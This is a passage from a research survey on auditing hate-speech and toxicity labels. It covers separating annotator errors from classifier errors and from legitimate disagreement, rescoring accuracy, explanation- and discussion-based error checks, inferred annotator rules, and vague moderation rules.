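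In 36 of the 58 annotator errors, the annotators had chosen the wrong category. Vidgen and colleagues call the other 22 path dependency errors. Annotators first had to decide whether a tweet was about East Asia. If it was not, it counted as neutral and needed no further labels. The researchers had replaced the hashtags with neutral topic markers so that a hostile hashtag would not sway the annotators, and had told them not to rely on a marker alone. For example, "Love being out in the sun" is not about East Asia even when a marker for East Asia follows it. In the 22 cases, annotators had marked an irrelevant tweet as relevant, often because of a hashtag, and had gone on to label it in detail, which could not produce the correct label however careful they were.

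These annotators made their mistake one question before the question about hostility, so the definition of "hostility" may be fine. A reviewer who sees only the final label might conclude that they had misunderstood the definition, and rewrite it. Reviewers can find such errors more easily if the project has kept the annotators' answers to every question.

One year later, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, used the same method on a classifier for tweets that combine text with an image. The possible labels were hate, counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and none of these. The researchers judged each disagreement against their codebook and found annotator error in 25% and model error in 66%. In the remaining 9%, neither the annotators nor the classifier had chosen the right label.

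That third outcome requires at least three possible labels, because with only two, one side must be right if there is a right answer. An auditor who asks only whether the classifier was right will record such a case as a model fault and leave the wrong label in the dataset. The label was wrong in about a third of the disagreements (the 9% plus the 25%). The experts working for Vidgen and colleagues had met the same problem earlier, when they adjudicated between annotators. In 347 of the 4,478 tweets on which the annotators disagreed, the expert chose a category that neither annotator had picked.

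The highest share comes from a review of HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 English posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, found that their classifier disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these independently and identified 335, or 56%, as problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" used derogatory language about an identity group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. In other cases, annotators had distinguished inconsistently between offensive and hateful posts.

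"Problematic" is a looser word than "wrong". Annotators may draw a line inconsistently because the guidelines did not define it, in which case neither label is an annotator fault. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements. They do not report how often the two reviewers agreed, so it is hard to tell how reliable the figure is.

### Rescoring the classifier

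Vidgen and colleagues counted edge cases as model errors, which is why they report that the model caused 83% of the errors. But they define an edge case as a somewhat ambiguous tweet for which the classifier's answer has some merit. The most common kind of edge case was confusion between hostility and criticism, which the human annotators had also struggled to tell apart. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.27 for criticism, compared with 0.64 for neutral tweets.

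The classifier's measured performance depends on how the auditor treats these cases. Let *N* be the number of test items (2,000 in the 2020 audit), *D* the number of disagreements (340), *a* the number of disagreements in which the annotators were wrong and the classifier right (58), and *b* the number of edge cases (about 156).

| Treatment | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | (*N* − *D*) / *N* = 1,660 / 2,000 | 83.0% |
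| Annotator errors credited to the classifier | (*N* − *D* + *a*) / *N* = 1,718 / 2,000 | 85.9% |
| Edge cases also set aside | (*N* − *D* + *a*) / (*N* − *b*) = 1,718 / 1,844 | 93.2% |

Counting the edge cases as correct, instead of setting them aside, gives 93.7%. Correcting the labels therefore adds about three points, and counting the edge cases as correct adds another seven or eight. A company advertising this classifier could report an error rate of 7% rather than 17% without changing how it works.

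The 93% is too high. Some of the edge cases are not borderline in this report's sense, because the codebook settles them. Annotators could give each tweet only one category, and when a tweet fit several, the codebook ranked them, with criticism above discussion of prejudice. In one tweet that contained both, the annotators chose criticism and the classifier chose discussion of prejudice. The classifier's answer has some merit, but the rule supports the annotators' label, so this is a model fault. Under the codebook, a criticism can also become hostility through its wording, as in "It's just like the CCP to hide information", and the classifier tended to get such tweets wrong. The 46% is therefore an upper limit on the share of borderline cases among the disagreements.

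The calculation is also lopsided, because nobody looked for edge cases or wrong labels among the 1,660 tweets on which the classifier and the label agreed. For the same reason, Vidgen and colleagues warn that the 17% is not the share of their whole dataset that is mislabelled. The 58 wrong labels are 2.9% of the 2,000 tweets, and the tweets they did not review may include more.

The 85.9% figure is more useful for a platform that intends to enforce its rules as written. The higher figure is appropriate only if the platform would accept either answer in every edge case.

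Eilertsen and colleagues rescored their classifier after deleting the 335 problematic posts from the test set. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% and F1 from 0.68 to 0.80. Deleting disagreements always raises accuracy, whether or not the labels were wrong. Removing any 335 of the 597 disagreements, even at random, would leave 1,325 correct answers out of 1,587, or 83.5%. (The reported figure is probably lower because the main scores are averages over five training runs, which would not all have made the same errors.) The improvement is therefore evidence that faulty labels had lowered the classifier's scores only to the extent that the reviewers judged the individual posts correctly.

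The gain is smaller in the audit by Botelho and colleagues. Their classifier was 78.5% accurate on 502 test tweets, so it disagreed with the annotators on about 108. If the audit covered all of these, counting the 25% that were annotator errors as correct raises the classifier's accuracy to about 84%. The 9% in which neither side was right don't raise it further, because the classifier is still wrong under the corrected label.

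### Why the shares differ

| Audit | How the data got its labels | Disagreements reviewed | Label doubted or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Aken and colleagues, Wikipedia false positives | Human raters, with no official definitions published | 200 | 53% |
| Same audit, Wikipedia false negatives | As above | 200 | 23% |
| Same audit, Twitter | Crowd workers; definition available to the reviewers | 113 | about 10% |
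| Vidgen and colleagues | Trained annotators, expert adjudication | 340 | 17% |
| Botelho and colleagues | Trained annotators, expert adjudication | about 108 | 34%, including 9% where the classifier was also wrong |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Crowdsourcing, several annotators per post | 597 | 56% |

The figures in the last column differ partly because the reviewers counted different things, so they should not be used to rank the datasets. Vidgen and colleagues counted edge cases separately from annotator errors, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues counted inconsistent boundaries between categories as problems with the labels. If the 2020 audit had grouped its edge cases with its annotator errors, its share would have been 63% instead of 17%, higher than the HateXplain figure.

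Reviewers need the guidelines to check labels against. The company behind the Wikipedia labels had published no official definitions of its categories, only a loose description of toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Two sensible people can apply that description to the same comment and disagree. When van Aken and colleagues say that a comment does or does not meet it "in our view", they may sometimes be replacing the annotator's opinion with their own. For the tweets, they had the dataset creators' definition of hate speech, and they questioned far fewer labels.

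Reviewers who apply their own guidelines can find many errors. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that 48.7% of the labels in a hate speech dataset were wrong. Under their guidelines, the reviewers took account of who was speaking, so a slur could be acceptable if the writer was quoting it, reclaiming it or using it about themselves. Annotators who followed different instructions perfectly could still have produced labels that the reviewers counted as wrong, so some of the 48.7% may reflect different guidelines rather than carelessness.

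Training helps annotators, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Botelho and colleagues took their tweets from an existing dataset whose original annotators had a kappa of only 0.15. Their own trained annotators reached 0.40 on a harder version of the task. Botelho and colleagues still found wrong labels in a larger share of disagreements than van Aken and colleagues did among tweets labelled by crowd workers.

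One likely reason is the content. Half of Botelho and colleagues' tweets came from a keyword search designed to find more hate, especially covert hate, and jokes that depend on both a picture and a caption are easy to misread. The annotators disagreed about at least one part of their labels for 51% of the tweets. Vidgen and colleagues also took half of their tweets from a search, for hashtags hostile to East Asia. Such searches give a classifier more harmful examples to learn from, but they may also bring in more posts near the line between harsh criticism and abuse, and so produce more edge cases than an ordinary day's posts would.

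Who reviews the errors also matters. Vidgen and colleagues, like Botelho and colleagues, reviewed labels made under their own codebook, so they knew what each rule was meant to cover. They had also built the dataset and the classifier, which gave them some reason to want both to look good. Van Aken and colleagues and the reviewers of HateXplain judged other people's labels. Outsiders have less reason to protect the labels, but they are more likely to misunderstand how the annotators were supposed to apply them.

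An audit with a single reviewer can report several times as many wrong labels as one that requires a unanimous decision. In the recheck of 91 German newspaper comments for *Digital Guardians*, each of the four annotators disagreed with the existing labels on between 16 and 26 comments (18% to 29%), but all four rejected the label on only 5%. The annotators agreed with one another on only 51 of the 91 comments, and in some cases the text alone did not give them enough context to decide. Because the sample was not limited to disagreements, the researchers could use it to estimate that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 labels in the whole test set were wrong.

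Finally, the share of disagreements that are annotator errors depends on the classifier. If the 2020 classifier had made none of its 126 plain errors and everything else had stayed the same, 214 disagreements would remain. The 58 annotator errors would then make up 27% of disagreements instead of 17%, so the labels would look worse although none had changed.

The figures from 2018 to 2021 describe classifiers that have since been overtaken, so they cannot show what share of a current model's errors are annotator faults. The lists of difficult language also need to be checked before they are applied to current models, since a modern language model may handle rhetorical questions correctly and fail on something else.

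### Comparing the errors of several classifiers

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a recent audit, shows how different the errors of two kinds of classifier can be. The researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The researchers then gave the language model GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and compared it with two smaller models they had trained on the labels. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 (an average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments) of 0.80, and the better of the small models had 0.77.

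Before rereading the errors, Bazaid and Zubiaga grouped them by which of four systems had failed. The systems were the two small models, GPT-5.6 Terra with worked examples in its instructions, and GPT-5.6 Terra without them. One coder then assigned each of 245 errors to a single category. The researchers started with an existing classification of sexist content and added categories for patterns it did not cover.

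Both versions of GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 89 comments that both small models had passed. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. The small models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. In 21 of these, a generalisation about women was part of a longer story, and another 20 told women what their role should be or praised them in a patronising way. Reading each system's errors separately would have made this contrast harder to see, because the shared errors would have been mixed in.

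The annotators' individual votes roughly indicate how secure these judgements are. Of the 35 comments containing religious or modesty advice, all three annotators labelled 23 "not sexist" and were split on the other 12, so the case for a model fault is stronger for the 23. Split votes are common among errors in general. Depending on the model and the dialect, GPT-5.6 Terra and the small models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that divided the annotators, and on 9% to 23% of those that did not.

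Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge limits to their audit. Only one person coded the errors. The counts also show how the errors were distributed across kinds of comment, but not how often the models misjudge each kind. For example, 35 errors on comments about modesty could be a low rate if the test set contains hundreds of such comments.

The categories mostly describe the comment and take the majority label as correct, so an auditor looking for annotator faults would have to reread some of the comments. The obvious place to start is the 48 comments that all four systems got wrong, though each label still has to be checked against the guidelines. In 11 of these, the coder saw a derogatory generalisation about women, but most annotators had chosen "not sexist". Under the guidelines, anything that demeans women or reinforces stereotypes about them is sexist, so these labels look like annotator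 faults. Another 11 were attacks on a particular woman. The guidelines do not treat criticism of a woman as sexist if it is unrelated to her gender, so here the annotators may well have been right and all four systems wrong. The four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* all made a similar mistake when they classified abuse of individuals as hate speech.

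## How can a wrong label be told from a legitimate difference of judgement?

Rereading a comment can show whether its label fits the guidelines, but usually not why the annotator chose it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that women are bad at science, and the chatbot replies by asking about the weather. A rater labels the reply "unsafe", but the expert label is "safe". The rater may have judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Perhaps the instructions do not say whether changing the subject is acceptable, and the rater decided it is not. Or the rater may believe a chatbot should always object to bigotry, whatever the instructions say.

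A rater may disagree with a label because they misread the task, because the rule is unclear, or because their values differ from those behind the label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division and points out that each cause needs its own response. Better training or quality checks can prevent misreadings, and clearer wording can fix an unclear rule. Where values differ, somebody has to decide how far the rules should accommodate each view.

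The label is "unsafe" in all three cases, so an auditor needs other evidence. Researchers have looked for it by asking annotators for their reasons, by inferring each annotator's rule from many labels, and by letting annotators discuss their disagreements.

### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, devised a procedure in which annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations. They studied sentence inference, not harmful content. In this task, annotators assume that a premise is true and decide whether a hypothesis is then true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). Four people worked in two rounds on 500 sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators.

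In the first round, each annotator chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which gave 1,933 explanations. In the second round, at least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed. They said whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

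A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it answers "yes" to their own explanation. If even one of them does, the label stands. The other annotators' opinions do not affect the result.

In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave this pair three different labels.

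| Label | Explanation, shortened | Its author, second round | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | No | All no |
| Neutral | The premise says only how low the price may be | Yes | All yes |
| Neutral | The premise does not give a maximum price | Yes | All yes |
| Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | Two yes, one no |

Only "neutral" remains valid under the rule. "Contradiction" is an error because the annotator who wrote its explanation no longer found it sensible, although two of the other annotators did.

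The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. The remaining 749 average 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement remained. Removing the errors raised agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, from 0.35 to 0.50. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only labels with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators approved. This left 642 labels and raised agreement to 0.69, but removing labels that other people reject raises agreement almost by definition.

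Letting annotators judge their own explanations is attractive for harmful content. If only one annotator recognises a coded insult, the label survives as long as that annotator stands by it, whereas a majority vote would remove it.

The procedure finds slips and changes of mind, but it can easily miss a misunderstanding that the annotator still holds. An annotator who thinks the forum's rule bans the word "idiot" will label "He called me an idiot" as harmful, explain that it contains the word, and probably approve that explanation a month later. An auditor who has written guidelines should therefore also check the explanations against them.

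Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that whether annotators rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the sentence pair. Their model estimates that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels, compared with about 21% for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for someone one standard deviation less self-critical. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators. Even so, a project that counts self-rejected labels could easily mistake its most self-critical annotator for its worst annotator.

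The reanalysis also suggests that the usual way of counting errors overstates their number on ambiguous items. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were nine times higher for ambiguous pairs than for others. When they counted only labels that the annotators later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. Annotators apparently stood by many labels that differed from the consensus. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous pairs.

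### Can the reasons be trusted?

Oesterling and colleagues doubt that asking annotators for their reasons is reliable. They cite psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision and may make up a plausible reason afterwards. Chew and colleagues reply that the annotators in this dataset wrote their explanations while labelling. That probably helps, but an annotator can still react to a comment first and think of a reason a few seconds later.

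If an annotator flags a comment because they dislike its author, but then gives a reason that the guidelines support, the label is still right. An invented reason matters more when the auditor wants to stop the annotator making similar mistakes, because correcting that reason may not change how the annotator labels.

Explanations are also slow to collect. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per sentence pair for all four combined. *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models generate and validate the explanations instead.

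### Rechecking labels for toxic comments

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, used a related procedure on Reddit comments. Three annotators read each comment in its thread. If they found it toxic, they answered questions about its main implication, such as whom it was about and whether it was negative. For 47 English comments, each annotator later reviewed their own answers alongside those of the other two. They corrected their own errors and said what kind of disagreement remained.

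Annotators sometimes gave different answers that were all correct. For example, one comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey mentioned both the harm to Turkish Muslims and President Erdogan's conduct, and annotators chose different subjects for its main implication. The researchers call such disagreements orthogonal. They call a disagreement subjective if annotators preferred different readings but accepted the others as valid. In the small share of disagreements that remained, annotators rejected another annotator's reading altogether.

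The share of disagreements caused by error depended on the question. For 45% of the comments, the annotators initially disagreed about whether the implication was negative, neutral or positive, and nearly half of these disagreements were due to error alone. For 66%, they initially disagreed about whether the implication concerned the past, present or future. Only about one in sixteen of these disagreements was due to error alone, and more than half involved compatible answers. A low agreement score can therefore indicate careless work on one question and a badly designed form on another.

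These results do not show how often annotators are wrong about toxicity. Schouten and colleagues chose comments on which all three annotators had already agreed about the opening questions, including whether the comment was potentially toxic. The annotators could also see one another's answers, and some may have conceded an error to avoid an argument. Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed annotators one another's explanations too, but removed the names to reduce this kind of pressure.

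### Inferring an annotator's rule from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues fit a small, readable model to each annotator's existing labels, without asking the annotators anything. They treat this model, which they call an Annotator Policy Model, as an approximation of the rule that the annotator follows.

The method needs a list of concepts that might matter to an annotator. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in a dataset of chatbot conversations. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, for example replacing "bullets" and "gunpowder" with "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software marked which concepts occurred in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are supposed to be facts about the text, such as a mention of a weapon, and the annotator's rule determines whether that mention makes the text unsafe.

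A simple learning program then looks for a rule that predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts. The rule can take either of two forms. One is a list of combinations, any of which is enough to make a text unsafe:

unsafe if (concept A and concept B) or (concept C) or …

The other gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights of those that are present:

score = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … , with every *w* ≥ 0

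Here *x* is 1 if the concept occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, and *b* is a starting value, normally negative. The model predicts "unsafe" when the score is above zero. In both forms, a text is safe by default, and the concepts in it can make it less safe but never safer.

That restriction keeps the rules short, but moderation policies are full of exceptions. If an annotator flags insults except when the writer is quoting them, the model cannot learn the exception unless the list has separate concepts for quoted and unquoted insults.

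### Checking the inferred rules

The researchers first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. On conversations about drugs and weapons, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of the models' labels. On a second dataset, overall accuracy was similar, but the lists of combinations caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the models had labelled unsafe. An inferred rule may therefore leave out much of what an annotator objects to.

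In another test, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, then fitted a model to each set of labels. As expected, the rules unique to the first model concerned drugs, and those unique to the second concerned weapons.

A rule can also predict labels well for the wrong reason. If most texts that mention chemicals also give instructions for making drugs, a rule based on chemicals will look accurate even if the annotator cares only about the instructions. To check for this, the researchers took texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe and had GPT-4o remove or change the concepts the inferred rule relied on, altering as little else as possible. The annotator then labelled the edited texts. If the rule describes what the annotator responds to, the label should change to "safe".

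The inferred rules and the annotators agreed on most of the edited texts. Some edits were poor tests because GPT-4o had only added a note saying the text was fictional. All the annotators in this check were language models, so it is less certain that the method captures what human annotators respond to.

### Misread tasks and unclear rules in DICES

The researchers then applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations, in which raters judged the safety of a chatbot's last reply. They made a new list of concepts that included what each party was doing, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted one model to each rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, and looked for rules that appeared in a rater's model but not in the experts'.

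Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these raters misread the task and judged the whole exchange. Other raters labelled a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough, so the researchers attribute this disagreement to an unclear policy. They give the same explanation for raters who objected when the chatbot asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

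The paper illustrates each pattern with a conversation but does not count the raters or labels involved. Its examples show that the patterns occur in DICES, but not how much of the disagreement comes from misreading.

Even the claim that these raters misread the task is an inference. A rater who understood the task but believed that a cheerful reply to a hateful message is unsafe would also produce labels that depend on the user's message. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. The obvious next step is to ask a few of these raters what they thought they were judging.

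Some raters may not have followed any rule. The 43,050 labels in the analysis come from all 123 raters, including the 19 whose work the DICES researchers had discarded for poor quality. A model fitted to the labels of someone who clicks at random will still contain rules if a few of the clicks happen to match a concept.

All three patterns also concern raters who were stricter than the experts, but in most of the conversations where the crowd's majority and the experts differed, the experts were stricter. To explain those cases, an auditor would have to look for rules that are in the experts' model but not in a rater's.

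### Experts have a viewpoint too

Experts' labels can serve as the standard for raters only on matters the policy covers. The policy doesn't cover deflection, so the experts' "safe" label for it reflects their own judgement, and a rater who disagrees has not broken a rule. Comparing raters with experts can obscure this by making the experts' view look neutral.

Relevant knowledge can come from lived experience as well as from a profession. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which annotators with lived experience of a topic saw texts about it differently from graduate students without that experience. An auditor who used only the students' labels as the standard might have recorded those differences as annotator faults.

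Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of raters with one another rather than with the experts. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat. The chatbot changed the subject, talking warmly about the wonders of nature and asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers treat this disagreement as a difference in values, though they do not claim that age caused it.

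The researchers had classed this same behaviour as a case of unclear policy when individual raters objected to it. Both descriptions may be right. The policy did not cover deflection, so raters fell back on their own views, which differed between generations. The researchers say that the boundary between ambiguity and differing values is often blurry.

### Letting annotators discuss

If annotators disagree because one of them overlooked something, discussing the case should help them agree. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without being given a definition of sarcasm. In the other, they were given a definition and decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

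Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, although some groups lost a member before the end. The groups discussed each case in two rounds of text chat. Each worker then chose a final label without seeing the others' choices, or marked the case as "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same final label.

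Workers said they had settled cases by pointing to overlooked details, exposing false assumptions or going back to the definition. Groups were less likely to settle a case if they attributed the disagreement to personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. With other factors held constant, the odds of settling a case were about one-ninth as high if every member called it subjective as if nobody did.

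An auditor who sorts disagreements by whether they survive discussion may mistake wrong labels for legitimate differences of judgement. The workers gave these reasons after they had talked, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. If discussion mainly separated mistakes from matters of taste, sarcasm cases would probably have been harder to resolve than the better-defined cases about people and places, but they were not significantly harder. A discussion can also fail because people say too little, and one worker complained that the others had replied with single words.

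Discussion improved accuracy on the sentences with known correct answers. Workers who reconsidered alone, or who saw the others' votes but could not talk to them, did not improve significantly, though these groups were small, with 24 and 26 people. *Cicero* (2018) reports a larger effect on a word-association task, where several turns of argument raised workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Both results come from tasks with known correct answers, which are often unavailable in disputes over whether a comment is hateful.

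Without an answer key, an auditor cannot easily tell whether a group was persuaded or one member gave in. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for conformity in groups that began split two to one. These groups were about as likely to adopt the original majority's label as not to, which the researchers take as evidence that workers were not simply following the majority. But the groups that did not adopt it include those that never agreed, so the result does not show that lone dissenters won over the majority as often as the reverse.

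Group reviews are more informative if the record shows how they ended. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators of toxic speech discussed the samples on which someone disputed the majority label. They usually reached a consensus, and recorded "No consensus" when they could not. They used a different label, "Cannot say", when they agreed that toxicity could not be determined, for instance because it depended on who was speaking. An auditor who sees "Cannot say" has reason to look for more context, whereas "No consensus" suggests that the annotators understood the sample and still judged it differently.

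### Adding context or adding a rule

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to find out before any discussion whether a comment needed more context or a clearer rule. They asked each worker to mark a range of acceptable toxicity ratings instead of a single point. A wide range means the worker is unsure, while two narrow ranges far apart mean the workers are fairly sure and disagree.

Their ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. To score disagreement, they take the share of one worker's range that another worker's range covers and subtract the share expected if the other range had been placed at random. They add up the results for each worker, average the totals across workers and reverse the sign, so a higher score means more disagreement. The scores might look like this for two workers and a scale from 0 to 1.

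| Worker A's range | Worker B's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.23 |

The workers in the top row probably need a rule, because each has a definite opinion. Those in the bottom row may need to see the rest of the conversation.

Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. New workers rated the comments with either the previous comment shown or five extra guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements. Showing the previous comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. The extra guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth with the most disagreement.

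A tenth of 50 is only five comments, and the most extreme scores in one round tend to be less extreme in the next even without any intervention. But this cannot easily explain the whole result, because the mismatched remedy brought no significant improvement. Extra guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous comments, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones.

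Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect. Context reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 3.5%, which was not significant by the researchers' standard. They suggest that workers who understood the conversation better may have discovered that they had different ideas of what toxicity means.

### When a clearer rule takes sides

One of the new guidelines in Chen and Zhang's study was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." This rule would settle many arguments over comments about immigration. An annotator who reads a proposal to expel a group as an attack on its members would now have to label it non-toxic, and an auditor could call a toxic label an annotator fault, even though the annotator's view of the comment has not changed and nobody has shown it to be mistaken.

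The study's instructions told workers that there was no single correct answer, because a guideline only had to say what to do when people disagreed. In a training example about the size of circular objects, two acceptable guidelines would each have produced agreement. One was to compare only the circles, and the other was to treat whichever object took up more space as bigger, even if its circle was smaller.

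Higher agreement after a rule change does not show that the annotators had merely misunderstood the old rule, because they may now be following a decision that some of them think is wrong. Oesterling and colleagues make a similar point about the principle that an AI system should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes that wording more precise has to choose whose understanding of freedom and equality to follow.

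For the rater who objected when the chatbot asked about the weather, the three kinds of evidence might look like this.

| | Reason the rater gives | Rule inferred from the rater's labels | Result of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | "The user was sexist" | Depends on the user's message | Rater withdraws the label |
| Unclear rule | "The reply doesn't answer the user, and the rules require an answer" | Depends on the chatbot changing the subject | Raters find that the rules can be read either way |
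| Differing values | "A chatbot should never let that pass" | Depends on the chatbot changing the subject | Raters understand one another and still disagree |

The inferred rule is the same in the last two rows, so labels alone cannot show whether a disagreement comes from an unclear rule or from differing values. Raters' reasons and group discussion can reveal the cause if raters are candid and the group does not press for agreement.

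An auditor who still cannot tell could draft a clearer rule, then ask the raters which label it requires and whether they think that label is right. If the old wording was the only problem, most raters should agree on the label and think it is right. If they agree on what the rule requires but many think the result is wrong, the dispute was about values, and the new wording has decided it in favour of one side.

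## When do the rules leave a case open?

Annotators can disagree about a comment that a rule plainly covers, so their disagreement does not prove that the guidelines are unclear. To call a case borderline, an auditor has to find what the guidelines leave undecided. A rule may be vague or fail to address the case, two rules may lead to different labels, or the label may depend on a fact that the annotators don't know.

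### Vague rules, conflicting rules and missing facts

"Only an idiot would believe that" is borderline because the forum's rule is vague about indirect insults. A rule may also not cover a case at all. If someone answers every post by one member with a picture of a donkey, the moderators have to decide whether a picture can be an insult, a question the forum's owners may never have considered.

Suppose the owners add another rule, "Users may freely criticise moderators' decisions". A user then tells a moderator, "You were an idiot to delete my post". Each rule is clear enough on its own, but one forbids the comment and the other seems to allow it. The owners have to decide which takes priority.

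"Dave is an idiot" is open for a different reason. The rule forbids it if Dave is another user and allows it if Dave is the writer's brother. A moderator who doesn't know who Dave is can't tell which applies, even if the rule is worded more clearly.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images and text can tell when a fact is missing. It breaks the public policies of platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules and records how the rules affect one another. For example, one policy bans depictions of sexual violence but makes an exception for those shared to raise awareness. The exception overrides the ban, so the two rules don't conflict, but a moderator who can't tell why someone shared an image still doesn't know which rule applies.

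Lu and colleagues call a case "decidable" if the rules it triggers lead to a single outcome, and "underdetermined" if a missing fact could change the outcome. In their test, the missing fact is the audience, the purpose of the post or both. Of their 2,166 cases, 1,248 are underdetermined. They deliberately included this many, so the proportion does not show how common underdetermined cases are on a platform.

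Two human experts averaged a macro-F1 of 88.9 out of 100 when asked which cases could be decided. The best of ten models, the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 64.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6. Giving nine of the models the relevant rules in broken-down form changed their scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses a language model to find borderline cases should first test how well it identifies them.

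Models given the same policy can also disagree over whether a rule or its exceptions apply. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 a moderation policy of 177 rules for the social network Bluesky and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. A common disagreement was over posts that Gemma 4 labeled rude and Qwen 3.5 labeled safe. On these posts, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

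Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27), which is consistent with a policy that doesn't settle how to classify these posts but doesn't prove that the policy leaves them unsettled. A model can cite an exception that does not apply, so an auditor would have to check each citation against the post.

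### Hart's penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, now a standard example of a vague rule in legal philosophy. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argues that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

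Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra. Nothing follows from "no vehicles" and "this is a bicycle" until somebody decides whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle for this rule. Similarly, "You are an idiot" is in the core of the forum's rule, while "Only an idiot would believe that" is in its penumbra.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the meaning of a rule's words does not settle even the easy cases. Suppose some citizens want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck still works, so it is surely a vehicle. But if the rule against vehicles is there to keep the park quiet and protect people on foot, there is little reason to exclude the memorial. Fuller argued that a rule is easy to apply when we can see that the case falls within its purpose.

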